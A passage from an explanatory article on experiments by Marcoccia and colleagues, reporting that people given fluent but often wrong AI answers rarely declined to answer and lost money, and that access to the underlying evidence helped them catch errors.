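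Payment made participants more careful. They requested advice less often, and those with AI access gave more right answers. Even so, most would have done better by declining to answer. In the second experiment, participants with AI were right on 17% of questions and declined 2%, so under the payment rule they lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

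Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people more readily decide they know enough when they read a fluent answer. Participants may also have assumed, reasonably, that an AI tool offered in a study would usually be right. The experiments do not separate these explanations or show how people behave when advice is mostly correct. They also did not vary whether the advice included expressions of doubt, so it is unclear whether such expressions would have made users more willing to decline.

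The participants had little chance to catch an error because they saw an answer without the evidence behind it. People did much better in the Synthetic Web experiment, where they could search for and read the articles themselves. The two groups faced different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that readers need access to the evidence and a reason to look at it, which a well-written wrong answer doesn't give them.
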